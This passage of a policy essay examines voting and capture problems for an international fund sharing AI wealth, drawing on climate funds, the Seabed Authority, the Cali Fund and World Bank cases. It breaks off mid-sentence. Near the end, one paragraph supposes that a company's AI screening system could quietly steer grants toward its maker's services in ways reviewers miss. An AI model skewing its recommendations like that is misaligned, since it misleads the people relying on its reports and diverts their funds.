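Supporters of parity, meaning equal or nearly equal representation for contributors and recipients, argue that each side has reason to respect decisions that the other could not impose. The argument has some merit, since recipients do use their seats to change what the Green Climate Fund does. In 2019 its board considered an African Development Bank request for $18.5 million in loans and $1.5 million in grants for a project for women farmers in Ghana. *Green Fund Board agrees on procedure for decision-making* (Bose, 2019) reports that board members from Saudi Arabia, Tanzania and Liberia asked why a project for very vulnerable women should rely on loans. The board approved the project and recognised that the grant share could rise. Contributors also use their seats, and at an earlier meeting they had cut another project's grant from $9.8 million to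 $2 million.

Developing countries also seem to trust these boards more than they trust the World Bank. Many of them had serious reservations about letting the Bank host the Loss and Damage fund. They accepted this for a trial period with 11 conditions, one of which lets all developing countries apply to the fund directly.

Giving the two sides equal seats still leaves countries and people unequally represented. The least developed countries number more than 40, but they have only one of the Green Climate Fund's 24 seats and two on the Loss and Damage fund's board. China and Saudi Arabia sit on the same side as Liberia, though they often want different things. The sides also don't match who pays. The United Arab Emirates counts as a developing country in the climate talks, but it pledged $100 million to the Loss and Damage fund, the same as Germany.

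Parity also doesn't guarantee that contributors will see a board as legitimate. Developed-country members called the Green Climate Fund's lack of a voting rule a "governance crisis", a description that developing-country members rejected. In the experiment by Dellmuth and colleagues, an equal say did the least to raise confidence, though they didn't test a board split between payers and recipients. Parity probably removes one serious complaint, that rich states run the fund alone, but people would still have good reason to complain if the fund were slow or corrupt or ignored the poorest countries.

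An AI fund would also need to decide which countries counted as contributors and which as recipients. If it copied the Green Climate Fund, China would sit with the recipients, although it is one of the two leading AI states. Countries could instead be grouped using the United Nations report on financing AI capacity, which sorts capacity into five tiers from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". These tiers would put China and the United States together, but they measure ability rather than payment, so a rich state with little AI industry could be classed as a recipient while being asked to contribute.

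### When contributors choose how much to give

The most serious objection is that equal seats mean little if contributors can decide how much to pledge, because a board can divide up only the money it has. When governments were designing the Loss and Damage fund, developing countries asked that it be able to commit at least $100 billion a year. Developed countries refused, and all contributions are voluntary. By February 2026 the fund had pledges of about $817 million and had received about $445 million of that. New pledges fell from $661 million at its launch to about $112 million in 2024 and $32 million in 2025. The United States gave up its board seat in March 2025, and Australia took it.

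Larger funds have also had trouble raising money. The Global Fund raised $11.34 billion at its replenishment summit in November 2025, short of its $18 billion target and down from $15.7 billion in the previous round. In 2026 Britain told the Green Climate Fund that it would halve its pledge for the current period. Chatterjee (2026), in *GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles*, reports that when the fund's board opened the 2028 to 2031 round that summer, France's member complained that five countries provided two thirds of the money. Germany's member warned poor countries that refusing new kinds of contributor would make them poorer.

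Parity probably didn't cause the shortfalls. Britain cut its pledge because it was cutting its whole aid budget, and the United States hasn't completed its IMF quota increase even though IMF votes are in proportion to money. Contributors will put billions into a fund they don't control. Governments pledged about $10 billion to the Green Climate Fund in 2014, after developing countries had refused to link votes to contributions, and roughly as much again in 2019, even though the United States gave nothing in that round.

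The best reply to the objection is that deciding how much money the fund gets is different from deciding how to spend it. A government that dislikes one grant can't usually threaten to leave over it, because leaving would also end the projects it likes. Once money is in the fund, contributors need recipients' votes to spend it. Recipients can also refuse the terms that come with new money. At the 2026 meeting they opposed any form of earmarking, and got the board to take an annex on new types of contribution out of the replenishment decision. Pakistan's member also insisted that non-state contributors should get no say in governance. The board opened the replenishment anyway and put off its decision on the contribution policies until 2027.

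This reply is convincing about terms but much weaker about amounts, since the recipients at that meeting couldn't make anyone pay more. Founders can reduce the problem by fixing each country's share of the contributions. The Multilateral Fund bases developed countries' shares on the scale the UN uses for its own dues. Governments still negotiate the total every three years, but a single country can't lower its share because it lost an argument on the board.

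They could also give the fund an income of its own. The Adaptation Fund was supposed to get its money mainly from a 2 per cent levy on carbon credits from projects in developing countries, so it did not depend on large donors when governments gave developing countries most of its seats. Then the price of the credits collapsed, and the fund had to ask governments for voluntary contributions.

A body that owned AI shares or collected a fixed part of AI profits would be closer to the Adaptation Fund's original plan, with far more money at stake. Recipients could use their half of the votes without worrying that contributors would reduce their next pledges, at least while AI profits held up. AI-leading states would probably want something in return for accepting equal votes, such as a cap on the levy.

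## Equal votes for states and votes by population

A board that gives contributors and recipients equal numbers of seats still groups states by whether they pay. An AI wealth body could instead ignore payment and give each state one vote, or weight each government's vote by its population. AI-leading states would reasonably ask why they should accept either rule.

### Arguments for votes that money does not buy

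One argument for votes by population is that AI systems learn from text, images and research that people in nearly every country produced. On this view, people who help make something valuable have a claim on what it earns, and that claim should give them a say in managing the earnings. Nobody can measure each person's contribution, so everyone's say should be equal.

Each step is open to challenge. Contributions were unequal, and much of the text is in English, so a rule that rewarded contributions might favour the United States. Engineers, chip makers and investors contributed too. The step from income to votes is probably the weakest, since a pensioner has a right to a pension but usually can't elect the fund's managers. Defenders of the argument can reply that income without a vote is insecure, as the 10 per cent set aside for other countries in Forethought's plan would be.

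Another argument is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and AI affects everyone. But the body would mostly decide who pays and who receives, and those decisions affect people to very different degrees. If people with more at stake should get more votes, recipients should get extra votes on grants and contributors extra votes on the levy. Equal votes are then a crude compromise, but they may be the best one available, because governments would fight over any measure of who has the most at stake.

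The argument from domestic democracy is that a citizen who pays a million dollars in tax has the same single vote as one who pays nothing. But the Global Justice Project, run by economists at the World Inequality Lab in Paris, notes in *The Global Justice Platform* that in Sweden between 1865 and 1911 the richest voters had as many as 54 votes each, and that in several dozen municipalities one voter held more than half the votes. The Project sees the IMF as the same system applied to countries.

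One objection is that a rich Swede had to keep paying tax after losing the extra votes, while a rich state can stop contributing. That is a strong reason to expect rich states to refuse, but it doesn't show that refusing would be fair.

The more serious objection to giving each state one vote is that it treats people unequally. India has roughly 150,000 times as many inhabitants as Tuvalu, so an Indian's share of a vote would be tiny beside a Tuvaluan's. Anyone who takes domestic democracy as the model should want votes to follow population, or perhaps its square root, as Penrose proposed. But governments would still cast the votes. If votes were proportional to population, China's government would cast about 17 per cent of them on behalf of people who can't vote it out.

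### Common heritage and the seabed

Governments have already tried to run a source of wealth for everyone's benefit. Metal-rich nodules lie on the floor of the Pacific, beyond any country's waters. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the deep seabed and its resources the common heritage of mankind, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made this treaty law. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) explains that no state may claim any part of that seabed, and that states must share the financial benefits of mining it equitably, with particular regard to developing countries. The claim to a share rests on the idea that the seabed belongs to no single state, not on what each state contributed.

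The International Seabed Authority, which has about 170 member states, administers the system. Under the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4*, the original treaty text, each member has one vote in the Assembly, and substantive decisions need the support of two thirds of the members voting. The Assembly elects a 36-member Council to do the executive work. Four seats go to large consumers or importers of the metals, four to the largest investors in seabed mining, four to major exporters, six to developing countries with special interests, and 18 to members chosen for regional balance.

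The Council first recommends the rules for sharing benefits. It must do so by consensus, meaning that no member formally objects, so any one of its 36 members can block them. The Assembly can send a recommendation back, but it can't adopt its own rules over the Council's objection.

The leading industrial states stayed out of the 1982 system. They disliked its obligations to transfer technology, its limits on production and the prospect of other states outvoting them. Governments renegotiated after the Cold War, and the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) gave the industrial states most of what they wanted. It removed the compulsory transfers and the production limits. Members also no longer had to finance a first mine for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. The voting changes were just as important:

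- The Assembly must act on the Council's recommendations on budgets, finance and every other matter that the Council also handles.
- The Council's consumers, investors and exporters each form a voting chamber, and the developing countries in its other two groups form a fourth. A decision put to a vote fails if a majority of any one chamber opposes it.
- The country with the largest economy when the Convention entered into force in 1994, the United States, may have a seat among the consumers if it joins.
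- A Finance Committee advises on all decisions that involve money. It decides matters of substance by consensus, and the five largest contributors have guaranteed places until the Authority can pay its way without members' dues.

If all 36 Council members vote, opponents normally need 13 votes to stop a decision that requires two thirds. Since the renegotiation, three of the four consumers can stop one by themselves. The renegotiators kept every state's equal vote in the Assembly but moved power out of it, and on money the Assembly can do little except refuse what the Council sends it.

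These concessions brought in most industrial states, but not the United States. The Authority's refusal to weight votes seems too simple an explanation for this, though Forethought suggests it in its rough review of voting structures. The American government helped negotiate the chambers and signed the 1994 Agreement, but the Senate, where a treaty needs two thirds of the votes, has never voted on it. Some of the senators opposed to it objected to sending royalties to an international body that would share them with other countries, and more votes for the United States wouldn't have met that objection.

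The United States has begun to license seabed mining under its own law. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that customary international law still requires the country to prevent pollution and assess environmental damage, because those duties are separable from the treaty's terms on who gets the minerals. This argument helps protect marine life but does not help poor countries get a share of the income. The Authority's head, Leticia Carvalho, has said that any unilateral mining would violate international law. American companies may soon test that claim. Members noted that some of the areas these companies have applied for overlap with areas reserved for the Enterprise (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 29 July 2026*, 2026).

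### What members have to share in 2026

The Authority has no mining revenue to share yet. It has issued exploration contracts but has not authorised any commercial mining, and talks on the mining rules will continue into 2027, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). By July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause on mining.

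Members have also not agreed on how to share the money. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) describes a Common Heritage Fund that is still a concept. The committee discussed whether to distribute benefits directly or indirectly, and whether to set conditions on how recipient states spend them. Jamaica, Costa Rica, Brazil and Argentina were among the members that wanted to keep other methods open (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 23 July 2026*, 2026). Bombaka and Tippet, in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, estimate that the current proposals would return almost nothing to developing countries. Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, commissioned their study.

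Even here, members must pay annual dues to keep their votes. A member that owes two full years of dues loses its vote unless the Assembly accepts that the cause was beyond the member's control. In July 2026, 49 members were at least two years behind, and the Assembly then adopted a procedure for applying the rule. The poorest members' dues are tiny (Cambodia owed $953 for 2026), so the missing payments probably reflect neglect more than hardship. Members must also attend to vote, and only 85 member states, about half the total, sent representatives to the July 2026 Assembly. The trust fund that helps delegates from developing countries attend the two expert committees was $115,418 overdrawn.

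The seabed is also an easier case than AI. Nobody owned the nodules when governments declared them common heritage, and nobody has yet made a profit from them. AI companies already have owners, and they operate under governments that can tax them. A UN declaration that human knowledge is a common heritage would raise no money until those governments enforced it.

### The Cali Fund

Genetic data is closer to the data that AI developers use. Researchers publish the genetic sequences of plants, animals and microbes in open databases, and companies use them to develop drugs, seeds and cosmetics, often without paying the countries where the organisms live. In 2024, at a UN biodiversity conference in Cali, Colombia, governments agreed on a fund to collect some payment from these companies. The fund opened in February 2025.

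Governments suggested that companies in these industries, including AI firms that work with genetic data, pay 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue. This applies to companies that exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. At least half of the money is meant for indigenous peoples and local communities. A company with $150 billion in profit would pay $1.5 billion at the 1 per cent rate, five times what it would owe under the Windfall Clause in the earlier example.

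The countries that belong to the Convention on Biological Diversity control the fund through their regular conference. A steering committee oversees the fund's work and a UN office holds its money. The members have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance, so they decide these by consensus. The United States is not a member of this convention either.

Payment to the fund is voluntary unless a national government makes it compulsory. The first company to pay, a British start-up called TierraViva AI, gave $1,000 in November 2025, nine months after the fund opened. Supporters had hoped for as much as $1 billion a year. A different voting rule would probably not have closed that gap, since the companies have no legal duty to pay.

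### The Global Justice Fund's double majority

The Global Justice Fund would rely on taxes instead of voluntary contributions. *The Global Justice Platform* (Bothe, Chancel and colleagues, 2026), the working paper behind the Project's plan, proposes taxing roughly the richest 1 per cent of the world's people, investing part of the revenue, and paying every country the same amount per inhabitant. The fund would spend 8 to 10 per cent of world GDP a year until 2060, compared with less than 0.3 per cent for all official development aid now. An AI wealth body could use the same voting rule, although the plan isn't about AI.

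A regular budget decision would need the support of 55 per cent of countries, together containing 60 per cent of the world's people. The Project prefers this to counting only states or only people. If each state had one vote and population was ignored, the 107 least populous UN members could pass a budget with only about 5 per cent of the world's people. A dozen or so large countries could pass one if votes were counted by population alone, and small states would have little influence.

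Fifty-five per cent of 193 states is 106.15, so a budget needs 107 votes in favour, and 87 states can block it. A group with more than 40 per cent of the world's people can also block it. On the UN's population estimates for 2025, India has 17.8 per cent of the world's people, China 17.2 and the United States 4.2. The United States and China together have 21.4 per cent, just over half of what they would need to block a budget.

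The Project also suggests a higher threshold for changing the fund's charter, such as 60 per cent of countries representing 70 per cent of people. Then 78 states, or any group with more than 30 per cent of people, could block a change.

| Group voting together | States | Share of people | Can block a budget? | Can block a charter change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 2 | 21% | No | No |
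| All 38 OECD members and China | 39 | 34% | No | Yes |
| United States, China and India | 3 | 39% | No | Yes |
| China, India, Indonesia and Pakistan | 4 | 42% | Yes | Yes |
| The 87 least populous states | 87 | 2% | Yes | Yes |

Finance ministries in rich countries would notice the second row. The OECD's members, which include most of the world's rich democracies, could join with China and still lose a vote on how much their own residents would pay. They could block a change to the charter, however, so it matters a great deal what the founders put in it. The Project proposes that the charter fix the types of tax and the purpose of the payments, and leave annual budget and tax decisions to the double majority. Contributors would probably insist that the charter also set the maximum tax rate or, for an AI body, the maximum levy on AI profits.

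A budget also needs 107 states in favour, however many attend. If only 85 came, as at the Seabed Authority's Assembly, no budget could pass. The fund would have to pay for absent governments' travel or let them vote remotely.

Population weights have one clear advantage over IMF quotas because they can change with each new set of population figures, without a negotiation. The Project expects China to have less than 8 per cent of the world's people by 2100, so China's share of the second count would fall by more than half without anyone having to persuade it to give up votes.

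### The European precedent

The Project presents its rule as close in spirit to the one in the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member governments vote on laws. A law normally needs the support of 55 per cent of member states (15 of 27) that together have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A blocking group must have more than 35 per cent of the population and include at least four states. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's people, but they can't block a law without a fourth country.

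If the Global Justice Fund adopted the same thresholds, the United States, China and India would together have enough people to block a budget at 65 per cent, whereas they fall just short at 60 per cent. The four-state condition would require them to find a fourth country, but almost any country would do.

The elected European Parliament must also approve most EU laws. But a majority of states and people can't decide how much each EU government pays. The governments must agree unanimously on taxes, on the sources of the EU's revenue and on its long-term budget, which is only about 1 per cent of its members' income. The Project calls unanimity on money a recipe for inertia, and it may be right. But these governments have shared courts, a market and a parliament for decades, and they still won't let a majority set their contributions. That is fairly strong evidence that the United States and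 China wouldn't either. So there is a precedent for weighting votes by population to make common rules, and perhaps to divide money already collected, but not to raise it.

The Project admits that some rich countries may refuse to join on these terms. It would rather start without the United States, China or both than give up full democratic rules to bring them in. If both stayed out, India would have nearly 23 per cent of the remaining population. An AI fund without them would be democratic in the Project's sense but short of money.

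As an alternative, the Project considers a gradual change in which votes would start at their IMF shares in 2026 and move in equal steps to population shares by 2050. It warns that rich countries might keep postponing the final date and that, while they held most of the votes, they could keep the fund small or tie payments to GDP. Earlier IMF and World Bank reforms give good reason to worry about postponement.

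Gradual change also offers the United States less than it seems. Its share of the vote would fall by about half a percentage point a year, from 16.5 per cent to roughly 4. If the fund kept the IMF's 85 per cent threshold for major decisions, the United States would lose its veto in about 2029, before the fund had finished building up its investments.

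## How a fund is captured despite its voting rules

A fund is captured when a party whose interests differ from the fund's stated purpose controls its decisions. A state that lost the argument over votes at the founding conference can still capture the fund, and so can a company with no votes.

Suppose an AI fund exists to help the poorest countries. Someone has captured the fund if it approves a data centre because its largest contributor owes the host country's president a favour, and the staff then write a paper on the country's needs to justify the choice. A contributor that argues openly for teacher training and wins the vote has not captured the fund, because it used influence that the charter gave it. A clerk who sells donated laptops is a thief, but has not captured the fund either, because it still makes its decisions for the right reasons.

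There is no sharp line between influence and capture, but a rough test is whether the board could write its real reason for a decision in the minutes. A fund can fail this test even if no one steals money or breaks a rule, so an audit that looks for missing money might find nothing wrong.

### Powerful members

*Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) distinguishes three kinds of power. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Structural power comes from a good outside option (what a state would get by staying out of the body or leaving it), when leaving would also hurt the other members. Informal power is the ability to get results outside normal channels, for example by lobbying the chief executive or shaping the agenda before the board meets.

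Stone thinks members strike an unspoken bargain. Weak states ordinarily have more formal control than their strength would earn them, but when a powerful state cares intensely about a decision, the others let it take over. They tolerate this because a state that could do well outside the organization can't credibly promise to obey a rule that badly hurts it. The interference has to harm the powerful state somehow, usually through bad publicity, or it would become routine. If the harm were too great, the state might leave.

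Some designs make interference easier. The IMF has a weak board and a strong management with wide discretion, which gives the United States what Stone's *Controlling Institutions* calls a "back channel". Courts are harder to influence because judges have to give legal reasons for their rulings.

The result can still be called capture if weak states accept this bargain, because their governments accepted it without the consent of the people the body is supposed to serve. Stone himself thinks the IMF has tilted so far towards American preferences that it has lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world.

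Informal power is clearest in the choice of chief executive. The World Bank's board can appoint a president by simple majority, and the United States has less than 16 per cent of the votes, yet every president has been American. By the same custom, a European runs the IMF. The Congressional Research Service's *Selecting the World Bank President* (2023) describes this as an informal agreement among members. An archival study from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found no such agreement at the start, only a decision by the Truman administration in March 1946 to claim the Bank's presidency.

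The custom that an American leads the World Bank and a European leads the IMF has outlasted several promises of open competition. Three candidates stood for the Bank presidency in 2012, and the American won. In 2023 the American nominee, Ajay Banga, ran unopposed. A year later European finance ministers endorsed Kristalina Georgieva for a second term at the IMF, and no rival had formally come forward, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Undemocratic gentleman’s agreement will further challenge next IMF managing director* (2024). By contrast, the African Development Bank chose its president from eight candidates in 2015.

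The UN Security Council recommends a secretary-general, and any of its five permanent members can veto a candidate. The frontrunner, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, received ten votes for and four against in a secret informal poll on 20 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Two veto-wielding powers reject Costa Rica’s Grynspan as UN chief in poll* (2026). Nine votes are enough if no permanent member objects, but two of the four votes against her came from permanent members. Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that the Council still had no agreed candidate on 4 December, although António Guterres's term ends on 31 December. A veto is formal power and not capture, but anyone who needs those five governments' approval has reason to avoid offending them.

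### Aid for temporary members of the Security Council

The UN Security Council's ten temporary members serve two-year terms and have no veto. Each has less than 0.2 per cent of the voting power on the Shapley-Shubik index, against 19.6 per cent for each permanent member. Going by those figures, a temporary member's vote would be worth little to a buyer.

*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compares the aid that developing countries received during their terms on the Council with what the same countries received at other times between 1946 and 2001. American aid rose by 59 per cent on average during a term, which would take a country from the sample's average of $26 million a year to about $42 million. The rise was nearly 170 per cent in the years when the *New York Times* wrote most about the Council, and there was essentially no rise in the years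 when it wrote least.

Aid to a country was at its usual level the year before its election, rose in the election year, and fell back almost as soon as its term ended. This timing counts against two other explanations for the increase: that a seat draws attention to a country's needs, and that a country wins a seat because its standing in the world is already rising.

The 59 per cent estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10 per cent level. Aid from UN agencies rose by 8 per cent overall, which could be chance, but by about 53 per cent in the most newsworthy years. Most of the UN effect seems to come from UNICEF, the children's agency, which the United States has long influenced.

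*Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) studied 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that temporary members of the UN Security Council also received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) added each member's votes on 2,530 Council decisions and found that only members that supported the American position received extra money. Countries friendly to the United States got it as American aid, and politically distant ones got it through the World Bank and the IMF.

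They argue that voters dislike paying an unfriendly government but can't easily trace a loan from an international body to their own leaders. In 1979, for example, Bangladesh sat on the Security Council and was voting against the United States more often in the UN General Assembly. American aid to it fell that year, but the IMF's commitments to it rose from nothing to $85 million, and then to $400 million in 1980.

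These studies show that funding is linked to seats and votes, but none has direct evidence of a deal. Dreher, Klasen and colleagues (2010) found that political influence lowered the quality of World Bank projects only in countries that were already economically vulnerable. Reform can reduce favouritism. Stone describes a study by Morrison which found that the Bank showed less favouritism towards developing countries on its own board after institutional changes.

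The strongest members of an AI fund would have more to bargain with. A state that leads in AI could do very well outside the fund by keeping the companies' taxes for itself, and it could offer or withhold chips and models. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect sharing to reinforce American and Chinese power, though they think a country with a market as large as India's might be able to demand better terms.

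If a treaty on AI safety depended on a few undecided governments, a grant from the fund would be a convenient way to win them over. The best protection is probably a fixed formula for dividing the money, because managers can't offer money as a favour to a country that is already entitled to it. But the formula would also make it harder for the fund to withhold money from a government that was misusing it.

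### Earmarked money

Earmarking means giving money to an international body on condition that it is spent on purposes the giver chooses. It bypasses the board without breaking any rule. If contributors and recipients have equal votes over a $1 billion budget, and an AI company then adds $3 billion for school tutoring software that runs on its own models, the board still votes fairly but controls only a quarter of the spending. The staff who run the tutoring programme also depend on the company for their salaries.

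Donors earmarked roughly three fifths of the UN system's revenue in the early 2020s. At the World Bank, they pay several billion dollars a year into trust funds, which have their own agreements and often their own steering committees. The Bank borrows most of what the IBRD lends, so the trust funds' share of its income depends on whether one counts borrowed money. The trust funds matter most for research and advice, much of which they finance.

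Dreher and Lang note that a government that gives through an international body shares the cost with others but loses control over how the money is spent. Earmarking its contribution for specific uses restores most of that control, and the government still benefits from the body's staff and reputation. The global governance scholars Devi Sridhar and Ngaire Woods called this "Trojan multilateralism" in a 2013 article on health funding.

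A high earmarked share doesn't prove capture, since it measures how much money the board can't redirect, not whether the donors chose badly. Money earmarked for polio vaccines may well do more good than money spent according to a board's compromise. The donor might also have given nothing without the earmark. The best reason for concern is that earmarks accumulate until a body's actual priorities are those of its donors. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) evidently thought this had happened, because in 2022 they agreed to raise their compulsory dues in stages until these covered half of its core budget.

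An AI fund with a handful of corporate donors would find it hard to refuse their conditions. If one company supplied 40 per cent of the money, the board would have to give up some independence or lose nearly half its budget. Companies could also give computing credits that work only on their own machines. A billion dollars of credits at list price might cost the company far less to provide, and the recipients would become its customers. A Windfall Clause could prevent this if companies agreed in the original contract, when they still thought the payments unlikely, not to attach conditions. Dividends are better still in this respect, because a shareholder can spend them as it likes.

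### Elites in recipient countries

Ministers and well-connected families in a recipient country can capture money after the fund has paid it out, by choosing which projects to propose and which firms get the contracts.

Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, looked in bank data for signs that elites were diverting aid. For 22 countries where World Bank payments averaged at least 2 per cent of GDP a year between 1990 and 2010, they compared each quarter's payments with the change in deposits that residents held abroad. They separated deposits in 17 havens known for bank secrecy, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, from those in 28 other financial centres, such as Germany and France.

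When a country received aid worth 1 per cent of its GDP, its deposits in tax havens rose by 3.4 per cent more than they otherwise would have. Those deposits averaged 2.2 per cent of GDP, so the rise was worth about 0.075 per cent of GDP, or 7.5 per cent of the aid. Andersen and colleagues call this share the leakage rate.

Deposits in the other financial centres did not rise significantly. Haven deposits jumped in the quarter of the payment, but not in the four quarters before or after it. The result also held when the researchers left out wars, natural disasters and financial crises, and when they used only the payments predicted from earlier project approvals.

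The data don't identify who owned the deposits. If local contractors had been moving honest earnings abroad, flows to havens should have been larger when local firms won more of the work, but they were smaller. The leakage rate leaves out money that people spent at home or hid behind foreign shell companies. Elite capture is the most plausible explanation, though the data don't prove it.

The 22 countries received only about a tenth of all World Bank payments, and leakage depended heavily on how much aid a country received relative to its economy. Leakage was around 15 per cent in the seven countries where payments exceeded 3 per cent of GDP. In the 46 countries where payments exceeded 1 per cent, it was about 4 per cent and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

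An AI fund could put many more countries into the most dependent group. If the Windfall Clause payment were split equally, each state would receive about $2.5 billion, which is more than 3 per cent of GDP in any economy smaller than $83 billion. If it were split by population, each state would receive about $60 a person, or 6 per cent of GDP in a country that produces $1,000 a person. Nobody has measured leakage at anything like this scale outside natural resources.

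Oil income may be a better comparison than aid. Andersen and colleagues cite earlier research that put the leakage from oil income at 15 per cent in countries with weak political institutions, and they suggest that aid leaks less because donors monitor it. AI wealth that arrived as a right, with no donor checking each project, would be more like oil income. The formula that protects recipients from powerful members would therefore make it easier for the recipients' own rulers to take the money.

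Equal votes won't fix this, and might make it worse, because governments on the board have little reason to vote for stricter checks on themselves. Favouritism between countries can also accompany favouritism within them. *Trading favors?*, a study of World Bank aid within countries, found that regions dominated by the leader's ethnic group received significantly more projects while the country sat on the Security Council, an effect it attributes mainly to IBRD loans.

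### Staff, contractors and private donors

The people who prepare decisions can also capture a body, sometimes for the sake of its budget. Until 2021 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, an annual ranking of about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2017 the Bank was seeking more capital from its members and needed China's support. Draft results put China 85th, down seven places from the year before.

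Investigators from WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the Bank, reported in 2021 that senior managers had pressed staff to find changes to the ranking that would help China. The managers included Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and aides to its president. The published ranking put China 78th. The investigators also found improper changes that had helped Saudi Arabia in the ranking two years later. Georgieva, who had since moved to the IMF, denied acting improperly, and the IMF's board kept her after reviewing the evidence.

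China had less than 5 per cent of the World Bank's votes, and no board vote decided its rank. The managers apparently wanted a successful capital increase, which they may well have thought was good for the Bank. This is a single disputed case, and it concerns a ranking rather than a grant, but an AI fund's managers would face the same temptation to please an unhappy contributor whenever they needed it to pay.

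A separate panel of academics who reviewed *Doing Business* found another conflict of interest. The Bank was scoring governments while accepting payment from them for coaching on how to improve their scores. The panel recommended that it stop doing both at once.

Private donors can shape a field with very few votes. In a 2009 *Lancet* paper, McCoy and colleagues traced $8.95 billion in global health grants that the Gates Foundation had made over the previous decade. Forty per cent went to international bodies such as the WHO and the Global Fund, and 82 per cent of the rest went to US recipients. Just over a third of the total paid for research, mainly on vaccines and similar products. The foundation has since provided around a tenth of the WHO's income, nearly all of it earmarked.

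Critics argue that this makes one family's preference for technical solutions the priority of a whole field, and that researchers who depend on the foundation's grants are slow to criticise it. The grant records don't show what the recipients would have done without the money. The foundation also paid for vaccines that governments had neglected. Its influence is worrying mainly because nobody could vote it out if its judgement got worse.

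AI companies would be less neutral than a foundation, since they sell what the fund would buy. The fund's technical staff would probably come from those companies, because few other people would know enough to judge whether a country needed its own data centre or could rent computing power more cheaply. The staff might also hope to return to those companies.

### When the fund owns the companies

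Owning shares creates a conflict of interest even if everyone behaves honestly. Suppose a fund owns 10 per cent of an AI company worth $1 trillion, and the fund's member governments are considering a safety rule that would delay the company's next model and cut the company's value by 5 per cent. The fund would lose $5 billion, and a country entitled to 1 per cent of the fund would lose $50 million, while the benefits of the rule would go to everyone in the world.

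AI-leading states already have a conflict of interest in regulating AI companies because they collect taxes from them. The fund would extend this conflict to AI-lagging states, which now have the least reason to go easy on the industry. Companies might find the fund a cheap way to win over many governments.

American states have been in a similar position with tobacco. In 1998 the cigarette companies settled lawsuits with 46 states by promising about $206 billion over 25 years, in payments that would shrink if cigarette sales fell. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion over its marketing of "light" cigarettes, and to post a bond of about $12 billion before it could appeal. The company warned that it might not be able to make its next payment to the states. Attorneys general from more than thirty states then asked for a smaller bond, although their offices had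 sued the same industry a few years earlier. The payments didn't give the industry complete protection, since the states kept raising cigarette taxes and smoking kept falling.

A good counterargument is that a fund paying people everywhere would also represent those who would suffer if AI caused accidents or mass unemployment, while an ordinary shareholder can ignore most of that harm. The fund's directors could push a company to be more careful, as the Sanders bill intends. The argument is persuasive if the fund judges its managers by how its beneficiaries fare, but much less so if it judges them by the annual return, which is easier to measure.

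The conflict gets worse if the same company supplies the fund's advice and tools. Suppose staff use the company's AI system to screen applications, and the system recommends that a health ministry spend $100 million of its grant on the company's computing services. If the company makes a 30 per cent profit, it earns $30 million, of which the fund's share is $3 million. The system could favour its maker even if nobody designed it to, and reviewers might struggle to notice a slight bias, especially if they checked the work with the same system. Intelsat's members resented COMSAT's double role for a similar reason.

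The fund could screen applications with systems from competing companies, but a body meant to share in AI's gains would probably own part of every company. It could hold non-voting shares, so that members couldn't use shareholder votes to protect profits, but they would also lose their say over safety. It could also ask for fixed annual payments instead of dividends. Members would then have less reason to protect a company's profits, unless it was close to bankruptcy, as Philip Morris said it was. But they would also give up most of the windfall if AI became as profitable as its developers hope.

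## How a fund can be held to account

Non-voting shares and fixed payments reduce a fund's temptation to protect the companies it owns, but someone outside the fund still has to notice when its managers give in to temptation. A body is accountable when others can demand reasons for what it does and penalize it for breaking its rules. Calling a fund accountable therefore means little until we know who can demand the reasons, what standard they apply, and what they can do about a bad answer.

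*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) separates accountability from vetoes and other checks that operate before a decision. A recipient government uses a check when it votes down a data centre, while an auditor holds a builder to account by finding that it overcharged and making it repay. Fear of an audit may also deter other builders from overcharging.

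### Who can demand reasons

Grant and Keohane describe two models of accountability. Under delegation, a body answers to those who gave it its powers, which for a fund means the states that founded it and pay for it. Under participation, it answers to the people its decisions affect. An elected government answers to the same voters under both models, but the World Bank answers to different groups under each, and it can't easily be accountable both to the US Treasury and to poor people in Cambodia.

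The two models explain why officials and campaigners often talk past each other. Bank staff point out that they report to governments, which can cut their budgets or end their careers. Campaigners reply that the villagers beside a dam can do neither. Grant and Keohane think both sides are right, because international bodies are more accountable than most companies, charities and powerful states, but they answer mainly to powerful states.

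Participation is harder to organise. If being affected were enough to give people a say, anyone who bought petrol could take part in OPEC's meetings, and nearly everyone on Earth could claim a say in the fund because AI affects them. Participation is workable for narrower groups, such as families who lose their land to a power line that the fund paid for.

Delegation would also be weaker in a body with its own AI income, since governments couldn't punish the body by withholding pledges. Its founders would need other ways to hold its managers to account.

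### Complaints from people whom projects harm

The World Bank set up its Inspection Panel in 1993 after protests against projects such as the Narmada dams in India. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) describes it as the first formal, independent route by which affected people could hold an international lender to account. Under the current rules, which the World Bank (2025) adopted by board resolution, a complaint goes through these steps:

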